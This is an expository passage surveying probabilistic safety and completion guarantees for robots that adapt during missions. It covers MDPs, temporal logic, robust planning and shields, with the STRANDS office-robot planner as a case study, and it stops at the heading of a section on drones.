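# Safety and Completion Guarantees for Robot Missions That Adapt Online

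## Robot missions, uncertainty and what counts as a guarantee

A robot mission combines goals to reach with conditions to keep. A delivery robot may have to visit three rooms without blocking the fire exit, and an underwater vehicle may have to find and inspect a pipeline before its battery runs out. Wheels slip, people step into corridors and sensors give wrong readings, so the same command does not always have the same effect. Engineers therefore tend to guarantee a probability that the robot will complete its mission. Since the 1980s, researchers in planning and in formal verification (using mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification) have worked out how to compute such probabilities, exactly or within bounds.

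The computation starts from a model of the robot and its surroundings. This model can go out of date during a long mission if, for example, a floor gets wet, a motor fails or a supervisor sends new orders. A robot adapts online when it changes its model, plan, goal or learned behaviour during the mission, and it is not obvious whether the earlier guarantee still holds after such a change. A safety guarantee is a proof that a bad event never happens, or happens with at most a stated probability. A completion guarantee, sometimes called achievability, is a proof that the robot will reach the mission's goal, either with certainty or with at least a stated probability.

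### The model and the computation

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define it by a finite set of states $S$ with an initial state, a finite set of actions $A$, a transition function and a set of labels. For each state $s$ and each action $a$ available there, the transition function gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that the robot ends up in state $s'$. The labels attach facts to states, such as "goal" or "hazard". The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In their running example, a robot moves through a grid of six locations, and from one of them the command "east" moves it east with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.4.

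A policy (called a "strategy" in many verification papers) is a rule for choosing the robot's next action. The rule may depend on only the current state or on the whole history, and it may give a single action or assign probabilities to several. Once the policy is fixed, the only remaining uncertainty is chance, so every event in the mission has a definite probability.

To find the best policy for reaching a goal, planners most often use value iteration. Let $V_n(s)$ be the highest probability with which the robot, starting in $s$, can reach the goal within $n$ steps. Goal states have the value 1 throughout, all other states start at 0, and for those others

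$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_{a\in A(s)}\;\sum_{s'\in S}P(s,a,s')\,V_n(s').$$

For each available action, the update averages the current values of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the highest average. If the location to the east were the goal, the value of the robot's current location in the grid would start at 0, then rise to 0.6, then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, then 0.936, approaching 1. In each state, the policy chooses an action that attains the maximum under the final values. Waiting a step does not lower the value, so "wait" can tie with the best move. The planner must therefore break ties carefully, or the robot may wait forever in front of a goal it could reach.

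The same recursion computes risk if the bad states replace the goal and a minimum replaces the maximum. It then gives the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve. The computed values approach the true ones from below, so stopping early underestimates both the chance of success and the risk. The first error is harmless, but the second makes a policy look safer than it is. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) lists several variants that address accuracy and convergence, including interval iteration, which approaches the true value from both above and below.

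### Two figures for one mission

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a building. A short route passes the top of a staircase, and a long route mostly avoids the staircase but goes through cluttered rooms. The robot can also stay where it is.

| Policy | Reaches the goal | Falls down the stairs | Never arrives, but does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Long route | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
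| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A planner that maximises completion sends the robot along the short route, while one that minimises risk never lets it move. Because a fall ends the mission, a robot that arrives with probability 0.95 can fall with probability at most 0.05. But a low probability of falling does not guarantee a high probability of arrival, since a robot that falls with probability 0.01 may still fail to arrive about one time in nine.

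If "reach the goal and do not fall" is treated as a single requirement, maximising its probability selects the short route, which meets it with probability 0.95, whatever level of risk the owner of the building had in mind. More generally, Xuan and Wang (2026) point out in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* that maximising the probability of two requirements together does not necessarily keep either one above its own threshold. They instead maximise the probability of the objective among the policies that satisfy the constraint with at least a stated probability.

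If the owner tolerates a risk of 0.02, the short route on its own is too dangerous, while the long route uses only half of the allowance. The best policy chooses between them at random, taking the short route with probability 0.25 and the long one with probability 0.75. Its risk is 0.02 and it completes the mission with probability 0.905. The owner may still not be happy with it, because the bound holds only before the route is chosen, and on one trip in four the robot takes a route with a risk of 0.05.

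Constrained problems often require both such randomisation and memory. In a small example by Xuan and Wang, the robot starts in one of two places with equal probability. From the first, it can try repeatedly to satisfy the constraint, succeeding with probability 0.1 on each attempt, and then go to the goal. A policy that remembers whether an attempt has succeeded achieves both with probability one, which no policy based only on the current state and time can do. From the second place, the robot must choose irreversibly between the goal and the constraint. If the constraint must be satisfied with an overall probability of at least 0.9, the best policy chooses the goal from the second place with probability 0.2, and the robot reaches the goal with an overall probability of 0.6.

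Suppose a spill raises the short route's risk from 0.05 to 0.20 when the parcel robot is already on its way. Its chance of arriving is now at most 0.80, although the earlier figure of 0.95 was computed correctly. A planner starting from the front door would now choose the long route, which has become better on both counts. But the robot has already left the front door, and the old figures do not include the risk of turning round on a wet floor beside a staircase. Even the best plan from this point on may miss the bound that the owner accepted at the start.

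### Writing the mission down

For missions more complex than reaching a location, researchers write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the most common choice for robots, "F a" means that a eventually holds, "G a" that it always holds, "X a" that it holds in the next state, and "a U b" that b eventually holds and a holds until then. The formula "¬hazard U goal" requires the robot to reach the goal without first entering a hazard. "F a ∧ F b" requires visits to a and b in either order, "F (a ∧ F b)" requires a first and b afterwards, and "G F a" requires the robot to keep returning to a, as on a patrol.

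Two fragments of LTL, safe and co-safe, correspond roughly to keeping safe and to finishing. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) explains that both have a meaning on finite paths. Any path that violates a safe formula has a "bad prefix", a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, while a path that satisfies a co-safe formula has a "good prefix", after which every continuation also satisfies it. A co-safe mission is therefore one that a robot can complete in finite time, such as "visit three rooms" but not "patrol for ever".

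Co-safe missions are practical to plan for because they reduce to a problem that value iteration solves. A planner translates the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that tracks progress. For three rooms in any order, the automaton needs eight states, one for each set of rooms the robot may have visited. The planner then pairs every state of the MDP with every state of the automaton, so that "in the corridor, with rooms one and three done" becomes a single state. The robot completes the mission when it reaches a pair in which the automaton has finished. Patrols and other endless requirements need a more elaborate method, which looks for groups of states in which the robot can remain for ever. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the computation required for full LTL grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but only polynomially with the size of the MDP.

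The technical use of "safety" can mislead, because a theorem about "safety properties" may concern whether the robot gets its work done. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone that should eventually reach its destination. This is a liveness requirement (something good eventually happens), and no finite flight can prove a violation, since the drone might still arrive later. If the drone has to arrive within 30 minutes, the requirement becomes a safety property, because a flight that has not arrived by then is a bad prefix, meaning that nothing the drone does afterwards can satisfy the requirement. Methods built for safety can therefore be applied to completion when there is a deadline.

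Probabilistic model checking uses algorithms to compute the probability, exactly or within bounds, that a model satisfies a temporal-logic requirement. It can be used for verification or controller synthesis. Verification checks whether a bound holds under every policy. Before the spill, the parcel robot falls with probability at most 0.05 under every policy, but after the spill some policies exceed that bound. Controller synthesis searches for a policy, or controller, that satisfies the specification whatever the environment does within its model. For a bound of 0.05, such a policy still exists after the spill, at least for a robot that has not yet set out.

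*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the field from the 1980s, when the aim was to prove randomised algorithms correct, and describes a clear recent shift from checking finished systems towards synthesis. The software is mature, and PRISM and Storm are the best-known general tools. Some of it runs inside robots. In one long project, mobile robots in offices and care homes replanned repeatedly as their maps changed. In a sea trial, policies from a probabilistic model checker outperformed hand-designed ones for an underwater vehicle that collected data from sensors.

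### Opponents, intervals and shields

An MDP treats everything outside the robot's control as chance. That suits slipping wheels better than it suits people, who have intentions, or attackers, who have bad ones. In a stochastic game some of the choices belong to another player. The turn-based version has the same structure as an MDP, except that each state belongs to one of the players, and value iteration needs only one change. In the robot's states it takes the maximum as before, and in the other player's states it takes the minimum:

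$$V_{n+1}(s)=\min_{a\in A(s)}\;\sum_{s'\in S}P(s,a,s')\,V_n(s')\qquad\text{where the other player moves.}$$

The result is the probability of success that the robot can ensure however the opponent behaves. In an example by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a human operator decides whether a robot goes east or west, and the robot decides how fast. An analyst can then compute what either one can ensure whatever the other does.

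A guarantee against every behaviour also covers behaviour that nobody would show. Suppose the long route has a door that a colleague opens nine times out of ten, and the robot is stuck if the door stays shut. If we model the mission as an MDP, the long route completes it with probability 0.9 × 0.89, or about 0.80. If we model it as a game, the probability is 0, because the colleague might keep the door shut. Both figures are correct, but only the first depends on a claim about the colleague's habits.

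Between exact probabilities and a free opponent lies the interval MDP, in which the designer knows each transition probability only to lie between a lower and an upper bound. Planners compute the robust value, the one for the worst probabilities that the bounds allow. Suilen and colleagues present this as a game against "nature", who picks the probabilities:

$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_{a\in A(s)}\;\min_{P(s,a,\cdot)}\;\sum_{s'\in S}P(s,a,s')\,V_n(s').$$

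The inner minimum is easy to compute. The planner gives every successor its lower bound, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the worst successor and raising each to at most its upper bound, until none is left. If the designer of the parcel robot had foreseen spills and given the short route a fall probability of 0.05 to 0.20 and an arrival probability of 0.80 to 0.95, the lower bounds would add up to 0.85. The remaining 0.15 would go to the fall, raising it to 0.20 and giving the short route a robust value of 0.80. The planner would then prefer the long route, at 0.89, from the outset, and the spill would do no harm. However, the robot would also take the long route on dry days, when the short one would have done better.

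For online change, it matters whether the transition probabilities in an interval MDP are fixed once or can change at every step. Suilen and colleagues cite Iyengar's result that both assumptions give the same robust value for memoryless policies when the intervals for different states and actions are independent. A guarantee from such an interval MDP therefore also covers probabilities that drift during the mission, as long as they stay within their intervals.

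Assuming that uncertain probabilities are independent can make a guarantee too pessimistic. Suppose a current helps a vehicle on the way out, with success probability $p$, and hinders it on the way back, with success probability $1-p$, where $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The true worst case for the round trip is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, but a planner that treats the two legs as independent assumes the worst on both and calculates 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Intervals also can't express every kind of change, because the standard algorithms usually require each transition either to be absent or to have a lower bound above zero, so that every model within the bounds has the same possible moves. This requirement allows for a slippery patch but not for a door that someone might brick up.

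A learning robot poses a different problem, because nobody knows in advance what its policy will be. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, including some whose consequences it does not know, and adjusts its policy according to the rewards it receives. A shield is a component that keeps such a robot from taking actions that the shield classifies as unsafe. It either blocks or replaces unsafe actions the robot proposes, or gives the robot a list of permitted actions to choose from. Designers compute the shield from a model of the safety-relevant part of the world, so its guarantee depends on that model rather than on what the robot has learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the idea, conceded that some approximate model of which actions are unsafe is unavoidable, and Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot prevent dangers its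 model fails to capture.

At the staircase, a shield with a risk limit of 0.02 would block the short route and allow the long one, but it would also allow the robot to stand still forever. A shield can help the robot complete its mission by blocking actions that put the goal out of reach, such as those that would drain the battery partway there. Even then, the robot is guaranteed to arrive only under further assumptions about how it chooses among the remaining actions.

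Shields that tolerate some risk can fail more subtly, by permitting actions that together exceed the risk limit. Könighofer and colleagues describe a robot with a risky action that leads to disaster with probability 0.1, a safe alternative at every step, and a limit of 0.1 on the total risk over four steps. If the shield checks only that the risk from the current step onward could stay within 0.1, it will permit the risky action every time, because the robot could always choose the safe alternative afterwards. A robot that takes the risky action all four times meets disaster with probability $1-0.9^4$, or about 0.34.

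A stricter shield has to be less permissive, meaning that it leaves fewer acceptable policies untouched. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can always keep a probabilistic bound and also leave every acceptable policy alone. In their counterexample, chance sends the robot into one of two states, each with a risky action. A policy can take the risk in one of the states and stay within the bound, but not in both. The shield observes only the state the robot has reached, so it cannot tell whether the policy would also take the risk in the other. When the bound is absolute ("never"), classical shields achieve both aims.

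### How strong the promise is, and what can change under it

Guarantees come in three strengths. A sure guarantee covers every sequence of events that the model allows. A guarantee with probability one may exclude some sequences, but only if their total probability is zero. For example, the robot in the grid could fail to move east forever, but the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $0.4^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. A threshold guarantee sets a bound, such as a probability of success of at least 0.95 or a risk of at most 0.05.

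For safety in an MDP, sure and probability-one guarantees are equivalent. A fall happens after finitely many steps, and any possible finite sequence of events has a positive probability, so if the risk of a fall is exactly zero, no fall can happen. The two guarantees differ for completion, where probability one is often the strongest available to a robot with unreliable motors. In a finite MDP, both depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. They still hold if an existing slip becomes more frequent, but they can fail if a new transition becomes possible. A threshold guarantee can fail in either case.

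Some changes do not invalidate even a probability threshold, because the model already accounts for them. In *Probabilistically Safe Vehicle Control in a Hostile Environment*, Cizelj, Ding and colleagues (2011) plan for a vehicle that has to pick up a load in a city and deliver it while adversaries move between districts. The state of their MDP includes the vehicle's estimates of how many adversaries are in each neighbouring district. When the vehicle sees an adversary leave for the next district, the estimate for that district changes, and the policy may choose another road. Although this looks like replanning from outside, the probability of success computed at the start already accounts for such reactions, because the model includes the adversaries' movements as random events with known rates. The model itself would change only if those rates changed or an adversary started to hunt the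 vehicle.

The model can change in four ways. Two of these are changes in the probabilities, as with the spill, and changes in the robot's abilities. *ROSA* (2025) describes a knowledge-based system for robots that reconfigure themselves, and its example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Both kinds of change may occur on one dive. The water may turn murky, so that the vehicle has to search from a different altitude, or its thrusters may fail, so that it has to recover them.

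The goals may change as well. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026), a catalogue of reasons for robots to adapt, includes tasks that someone adds, removes or updates during operation, and it warns that one mission can make others in the same environment unachievable. Lastly, the robot's learned policy or beliefs may change while the world stays the same. For example, a robot that has learned to take corners faster has a different risk of falling on the same dry floor.

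Tests can show how well robots cope with such events. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, run robot policies in pairs that are identical up to a certain moment, after which one run continues undisturbed and the other meets one of eight types of change. A benchmark of this sort measures how often a policy finishes the task after the changes that its designers thought of. A guarantee is a stronger claim about a narrower world, and four questions bring out how strong and how narrow:

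1. What may change during the mission: probabilities, abilities, goals, or the robot's own policy and beliefs?
2. What does the method promise about safety, and does the promise hold surely or up to a stated risk?
3. What does it promise about completion: arrival for sure, with probability one, above a threshold, or nothing at all?
4. On which assumptions do both promises rest?

The last question usually takes the longest to answer. It covers how accurate the model is, how reliably the sensors identify the robot's state, what happens between a change and the start of the new plan, and the horizon, which is the number of future steps over which the method computes a risk. A robot that falls on one staircase passage in a thousand looks safe over a single delivery, but over a thousand deliveries its probability of falling at least once is about 0.63, if the passages are independent.

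## An office robot that plans with a Markov decision process

The EU-funded STRANDS project ran mobile robots in offices and a care home for weeks at a time. The robots patrolled corridors, checked fire doors, guided visitors and carried parcels. They had no control over the doors on their way, so for many missions no policy could ensure completion with probability one. The usual methods for minimising travel time assume that such a policy exists. If every policy may leave the robot stuck at a closed door forever, the expected completion time is infinite for all of them, so minimising it gives no way to choose between them.

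*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (2019) describes the planner Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues developed for these robots. The planner maximises the probability of completing the whole mission and, when that is no longer possible, completes as much as it can. Among plans equally good on both counts, it picks the fastest.

### A map with odds for each time of day

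The designer first lays a graph over the floor plan. Its nodes are places that matter for the robot's work, and its edges are moves between them. Each edge is labelled with the driving routine for the robot to use, such as ordinary laser-guided driving or a special routine for narrow doors. An edge that leads through a door also has a "guard", an action the robot must complete before driving on, usually checking that the door is open.

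Every time the robot drives along an edge, it logs whether it arrived and how long it took. A separate learning component uses daily and other periodic patterns in the logs to predict success probabilities and travel times for any hour. In one of the paper's examples, a robot drives past a staff kitchen. In the morning it arrives with probability 0.7, ends up at a different node with probability 0.2 while avoiding people, and gets stuck with probability 0.1. The attempt takes 8.5 seconds on average. At lunchtime it arrives with probability 0.6 and gets stuck with probability 0.4, and the average attempt takes 12 seconds.

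To build the MDP, the planner takes the predictions at one moment and uses them for the whole mission. Lacerda and colleagues call this a "snapshot". It keeps the model small because the state does not need to include a clock. However, a plan made in the morning still uses the morning's 0.1 chance of getting stuck at the kitchen, even if the robot gets there at lunchtime.

The state consists of the robot's location and what it has found out about each door: unknown, open or closed. Six doors allow 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and each further door triples the number. In the basic model, a door that the robot has found open stays open for the rest of the mission. People do shut doors, so Lacerda and colleagues also give a variant in which the robot forgets that a door was open and has to check it again. In both versions a closed door stays closed, so the robot never tries it again. Getting stuck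 is also final, although a passer-by might push the robot free. Both assumptions bias the computed probability of completion downwards.

### Measuring how much of the mission is done

Suppose the robot has to check three rooms without first entering an area where it would block a fire exit. In temporal logic, the mission is

$$(\neg\text{exit}\;U\;\text{room}_1)\;\wedge\;(\neg\text{exit}\;U\;\text{room}_2)\;\wedge\;(\neg\text{exit}\;U\;\text{room}_3).$$

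The automaton for this formula has the eight states for three rooms, plus a dead state for entering the exit area too early. Ordinary value iteration on the paired model, called the product, computes the highest probability of completion.

Once the robot encounters its first closed door, the full mission is impossible. Every action then has a completion probability of zero, so value iteration cannot rank them, even though the robot may still have two open rooms to check. Lacerda and colleagues therefore add a measure of progress defined on the automaton alone, not on the product, where a closed door makes the goal unreachable and so infinitely far away. Because the automaton does not model the building, the goal there is still a finite number of rooms away.

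Let $q$ be a state of the automaton, and let $AP$ be the set of basic facts that appear in the formula. These are "at the exit", "in room 1" and so on. The distance to completion is zero in the accepting state. In other states from which the formula can still come true, it is

$$d(q)=\min_{q'}\left[\,d(q')+\log_2\frac{2^{|AP|}}{|\delta_{q,q'}|}\,\right],$$

where $|\delta_{q,q'}|$ is the number of combinations of true and false facts that take the automaton from $q$ to $q'$. The fewer combinations lead to $q'$, the harder the step counts as being. The three-room mission has four facts and thus 16 combinations. When only one room is left, it is true in 8 of the 16, which gives a distance of log₂(16/8) = 1. With two rooms left the distance is 2, and at the start it is 3. The dead state gets a large fixed value. Progress is the amount by which a step reduces the distance, so each room is worth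 one unit here, and steps that increase the distance count as zero.

This measure is based on the formula rather than the work that remains. It counts impossible combinations, such as being in all three rooms at once, and treats a room at the far end of the building the same as the one next door. It also can't account for one room mattering more than the others.

One alternative for a mission that the robot cannot complete is to minimise how often the robot enters states that violate the task, as Guo and Zavlanos (2017) do in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*.

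### Three objectives in strict order

The planner now has three quantities to optimise, and it keeps a table of values for each: $V_p$ for the probability of completion, $V_r$ for expected progress and $V_c$ for expected time. For each action $a$ in a state $s$ of the product, it computes

$$v_p=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')V_p(s'),\quad v_r=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')V_r(s'),\quad v_c=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')V_c(s'),$$

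where $r(s,a)$ is the progress that the action is expected to bring and $c(s,a)$ is the time it is expected to take. It prefers the action with the highest $v_p$. If two actions tie, it takes the one with the higher $v_r$, and if they tie again, the one with the lower $v_c$. Lacerda and colleagues call this nested value iteration. Because time breaks the remaining ties, the robot also has no reason to stand in front of a goal that it could reach.

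The planner cuts the product off at every state from which no more progress is possible. Without this cutoff, a failed mission would accumulate time forever. The cutoff also lets all three computations converge. The ranking matters because a planner that only minimised the time until no more progress is possible might send the robot straight to the fire exit, since that would end the mission quickest.

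Probability of completion and progress can also favor different policies. One policy may be almost sure to check two rooms but unable to reach the third, while another has a small chance of checking all three and will otherwise check none. The planner chooses the second because it puts probability of completion first, although a designer can reverse that order. It also chooses an hour's detour over a one-minute route if the detour raises the probability of completion by 0.001. Lacerda and colleagues mention that the planner could allow some slack between the objectives, but they do not expect this to change much because the objectives are so closely related.

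### Three rooms and a fire exit

In the paper's main example, the robot has to visit three of the six rooms on a corridor. Each door is open with probability 0.9. Every move is certain to succeed except the direct drive between two particular points in the corridor, which takes the robot to the fire exit area with probability 0.2. The policy takes a detour around this stretch, so only a closed door can stop the robot, and it completes the mission with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Using the direct route once would reduce this to 0.8 × 0.729, or about 0.58.

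The policy takes 17.27 seconds on average, 18.27 if the mission succeeds (probability 0.729) and 14.58 if it fails (probability 0.271). The planner computes the figure for success by removing all states from which success is impossible, rescaling the remaining probabilities and recalculating the expected time. Failed missions are shorter because the robot skips the rooms it cannot enter. The separate figures are more useful to a scheduler than the average, since a robot that has been out for much longer than 18 seconds has probably run into something the model does not include.

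Lacerda and colleagues compare their planner with one that maximises only the probability of completion. It reaches the same 0.729, but its policy is undefined once success is impossible, so the robot stops at the first closed door. The difference is easy to work out if the doors are independent:

| Open doors (of three) | Probability | Rooms checked, ranked objectives | Rooms checked on average, completion only |
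|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.243 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.70 | 2.44 |

The gain averages only about a quarter of a room because most missions encounter no closed doors. But when the first door is closed, the robot with ranked objectives still checks 1.8 rooms on average, while the other robot checks none.

A third method, weighted skipping, assigns a penalty to each requirement the robot skips. It found the same policy in this example and is more flexible, because it can let the robot cross a forbidden area to reach an important goal. However, its product model includes every combination of skipped requirements, and it ran out of memory with eight rooms, while the ranked planner handled ten.

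The example also shows that this method gives only weak safety guarantees. In the model, the robot never enters the exit area, but only because a detour exists. The rule against entering it is part of the mission formula and has no risk limit of its own. Suppose one door is closed, so the mission has already failed, and the only way to the last open room is through the risky stretch. If the robot continues, it has a 0.8 chance of reaching one more room and a 0.2 chance of blocking the fire exit. The planner will send it, because 0.8 units of progress are better than none. The rule also stops applying when the mission ends. "¬exit U room" forbids the exit area only until the robot reaches the room, so the robot may park in the exit area after the third room.

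### In offices and a care home

STRANDS robots ran the planner in several buildings for up to four months at a time, with more than eight months of operation in total. Lacerda and colleagues give most detail on the largest site, an innovation centre in Milton Keynes covering over 2,000 square metres. Its map had 94 nodes and four doors where the robot, Betty, had to wait for someone to hold the door open. Before Betty started there, its developers expected it to work for two months without expert help, according to the University of Birmingham's *Betty, the autonomous robot, starts work as trainee office manager*.

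One of the robot's tasks was to fetch an object from one person and bring it to another. It drove to the sender, asked for the object and waited until the sender pressed a button or the time ran out. Then it did the same with the receiver. If the receiver did not take the object, the robot brought it back. It always finished at one of several resting places, to avoid standing awkwardly next to people. The MDP for this task had 10,976 states and the product had 16,672. Building the model, solving it and turning the result into an executable policy took less than seven seconds.

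The task formula counts three outcomes as completion: the receiver took the object, the sender took it back, or the sender never handed it over. The robot can therefore have a high probability of "completion" but make few deliveries. This definition is sensible for a robot that should not wait in an office all day, but readers need to know the formula to interpret the probability.

*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports on four deployments of the wider robot system in 2014 and 2015. The robots completed 8,444 tasks over 104 days and travelled 116 kilometres. They made 43 continuous runs, the longest of which lasted 28 days. A robot can stay "available" for a long time by doing nothing, so the team also measured the share of permitted time that the robots spent on tasks. It was 39% and 18% in the two 2014 deployments, and 54% and 51% in the two 2015 deployments.

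In 2015 the robots attempted a recovery roughly once every 30 metres of travel. They made 1,700 attempts after finding no valid path (707 successful), 325 after something had pressed the bumper (177 successful) and 263 after getting stuck on carpet (16 successful). A robot's chance of eventually getting free was higher than these success rates, because it could fail several times before succeeding. The planner's guarantee does not cover collisions, because the MDP does not model them. A lower-level controller was responsible for avoiding collisions.

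The model also omits most of what stopped the robots. Of the seven runs in 2015, one ended when a decorator switched the robot off, two because of bugs in the project's software, and four because of faults in other software or hardware. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. A completion probability of 0.729 does not account for any of these events.

The deployments are strong evidence that the planner is fast and sturdy enough for daily use, but weaker evidence that its predicted probabilities are accurate. Lacerda and colleagues evaluate model sizes, solution times and the length of the deployments, but they do not compare predicted completion rates with observed ones. Hawes and colleagues state that their measures do not capture the quality of the service. A direct test would collect all missions with a predicted completion probability of around 0.7 and count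 how many succeeded.

### When the model or the task list changes

The guarantee applies to one policy, one mission and one snapshot of the building. Within these limits it covers many changes, because the policy specifies an action for every state reachable in the model. An earlier paper by Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, *Optimal and Dynamic Planning for Markov Decision Processes with Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, describes how an obstacle in a university building diverted a robot to the wrong node. The robot continued by another route without computing a new plan.

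If the model and the mission are unchanged, replanning from the robot's current position gives a plan exactly as good as the rest of the old one, because value iteration finds the best action for every state of the product.

Relearning the model, however, can invalidate the original completion probability, as the spill did for the parcel robot. Suppose the robot has checked two of the three rooms, and new data lower the probability that the third door is open from 0.9 to 0.5. If the owner had required a completion probability of at least 0.7, the planner would have no rule for what to do next. Unlike an underwater robot discussed later, it does not verify a running plan against new data. It also does not add up risk over successive plans. Lacerda and colleagues criticise systems that simply replan after unexpected events for lacking guarantees. Their own planner has much the same problem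 once the snapshot is out of date, although it needs to replan less often.

The planner also treats the probabilities as exact, although they are estimates. If the robot has found each door open 18 times out of 20, its best estimate is 0.9, but a 95% confidence interval for each door runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. The probability of completing the mission is 0.34 if all three doors are at the lower end of that interval and about 0.92 if all three are at the upper end. More data will narrow the range, but the robot does not collect data evenly. Hawes and colleagues explain that the learned MDP steers it away from places where it has failed before. A corridor that the robot avoids yields no new data, so its poor record may stay in the model long after someone has cleared the obstruction.

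Lacerda, Parker and Hawes let users add tasks while the robot is on its way. The planner combines the current product with an automaton for the new task, starting from the robot's present state, so it keeps all progress on the older tasks. It then minimises the expected cost of finishing all the tasks. In their trial, the robot had visited the first of two places and was heading for the second, node 18, when a user asked it to visit node 9 and then node 14. It turned round, visited both, and then went to node 18. Each new plan took about 0.06 seconds to compute.

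This method assumes that the tasks are compatible. The planner can detect a conflict because no policy will exist, but the algorithm does not determine which task should take priority. A new prohibition may also come too late. For example, "reach node 0 without entering node 8" fails immediately if the robot is already in node 8.

Even compatible tasks can delay each other. The robot turned back because node 9 was closer, and if users keep adding closer tasks, it may never reach node 18. Each plan's completion guarantee still holds, because the plan includes node 18 and would reach it if no more tasks arrived. Only a deadline or a rule of precedence would keep the first user from waiting forever.

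If a designer used the ranked objectives for a growing list of tasks, one task's failure could also keep the robot from completing an older one. Suppose the robot has to check room A, and a second user asks for rooms B and C. If B is closed, the combined formula can no longer be satisfied, so the planner maximizes progress instead. If the robot can then reach only one of A and C, with equal chances, it will choose the one that takes less time, because each counts as one unit of progress. It may therefore choose C, which completes neither user's task, over A, which would complete the first user's.

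### Planning for a model that may be wrong

One remedy for uncertain estimates is to plan for the worst model that the data allow, as with the interval MDPs introduced earlier. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) takes this approach for agents that only have an approximate model of the world. It gives a lower bound on the true value as long as the true probabilities differ from the estimates by no more than an assumed limit. For the doors that were open 18 times out of 20, a robust planner would report 0.34 instead of 0.729. The lower figure remains valid if the robot later learns that a door is open only three times out of four.

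According to *Adaptive Bi-Level Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Learning under Uncertainty* (2025), no one can guarantee that robots will meet a probabilistic constraint without some prior knowledge of their transition probabilities. The paper's method gives each robot a deliberately high estimate of how often its moves have unintended results, then uses that estimate to derive a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the task. If the estimate turns out to be too low, the bound no longer holds.

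Another approach is to keep several models and learn during the mission which of them is right. A set of course slides, PRISM's *Bayes-adaptive MDPs*, explains this with a vehicle that may face a current from any of four directions or no current at all. Each possibility is a separate model, and all five are equally likely at first. The vehicle tries to move north and stays where it is. This can happen under only one of the five models, so the vehicle now knows which current it faces.

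An office robot could use the same idea for public holidays. Suppose nine days in ten are working days, when each door is open with probability 0.95, and the rest are holidays, when the probability is 0.45. Averaged over all days, each door is open with probability 0.9, as in the three-room example. But the chance that all three are open is 0.78 rather than 0.729, because closed doors tend to occur on the same day. This matters more once the mission has begun. If the first door is closed, the probability of a holiday rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and the chance that the next door is open falls to 0.675, while a planner with a frozen model would still assume 0.9.

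The guarantee is an average over the models, weighted by how likely each seemed at the start, so it is only as reliable as those weights. The method also takes a lot of computation because the state has to include the whole history, so planners usually use sampling and give up exact values. It also assumes that the right model stays the same throughout the mission. If the current can change direction, PRISM recommends a more general model in which the change itself is part of the hidden state.

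For some events, nobody can give a probability or even a useful range. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, a paper that shares a co-author, David Parker, with the STRANDS planner, let an action lead with a known probability to a set of states, and say nothing about which state in the set will follow. In their example, a robot on a hexagonal grid moves forward. With probability 0.8 it ends up in one of two cells ahead, depending on its exact position, which its sensors cannot determine. With probability 0.1 each, it drifts into one of two other cells. To find the guaranteed value, the planner takes the worst state of each set:

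$$V(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{\Theta}P(s,a,\Theta)\,\min_{s'\in\Theta}V(s').$$

This can describe changes that ordinary intervals cannot. A state in the set may receive all of the set's probability or none of it, so a single action can have the outcome "the passage is open or someone has blocked it". Yu and colleagues also cover endless missions, such as permanent patrols, which the STRANDS planner excludes. Their evidence comes from a case study on the grid.

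*Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a battery to this model and separates safety from completion. Its planner considers only policies that never let the robot run out of energy, whatever the environment does, and chooses among them the one with the highest worst-case probability of completing the mission. In the paper's example, a vehicle moves between 16 warehouses, one of which has a charger. With five units of energy left, it can spend two on a move towards the charger. The move succeeds with probability 0.8 and falls short with probability 0.2, but in either case a person may intervene and send the vehicle to warehouse 5. The planner therefore allows the move only if the remaining three units are enough to continue safely from warehouse 5.

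Worst-case planning has a drawback here as well. The vehicle can end up at warehouse 5 whether the move succeeds or falls short. If that is the worst place to be, the planner must assume that the person sends the vehicle there every time, and the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 no longer matter. The energy guarantee depends on fixed consumption figures for each move, which an ageing battery or a heavier load would make inaccurate. Yin and colleagues tested the method on simulated warehouse networks, where removing unusable states in advance made planning noticeably faster.

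## A drone that shares control with a human operator or faces an attacker

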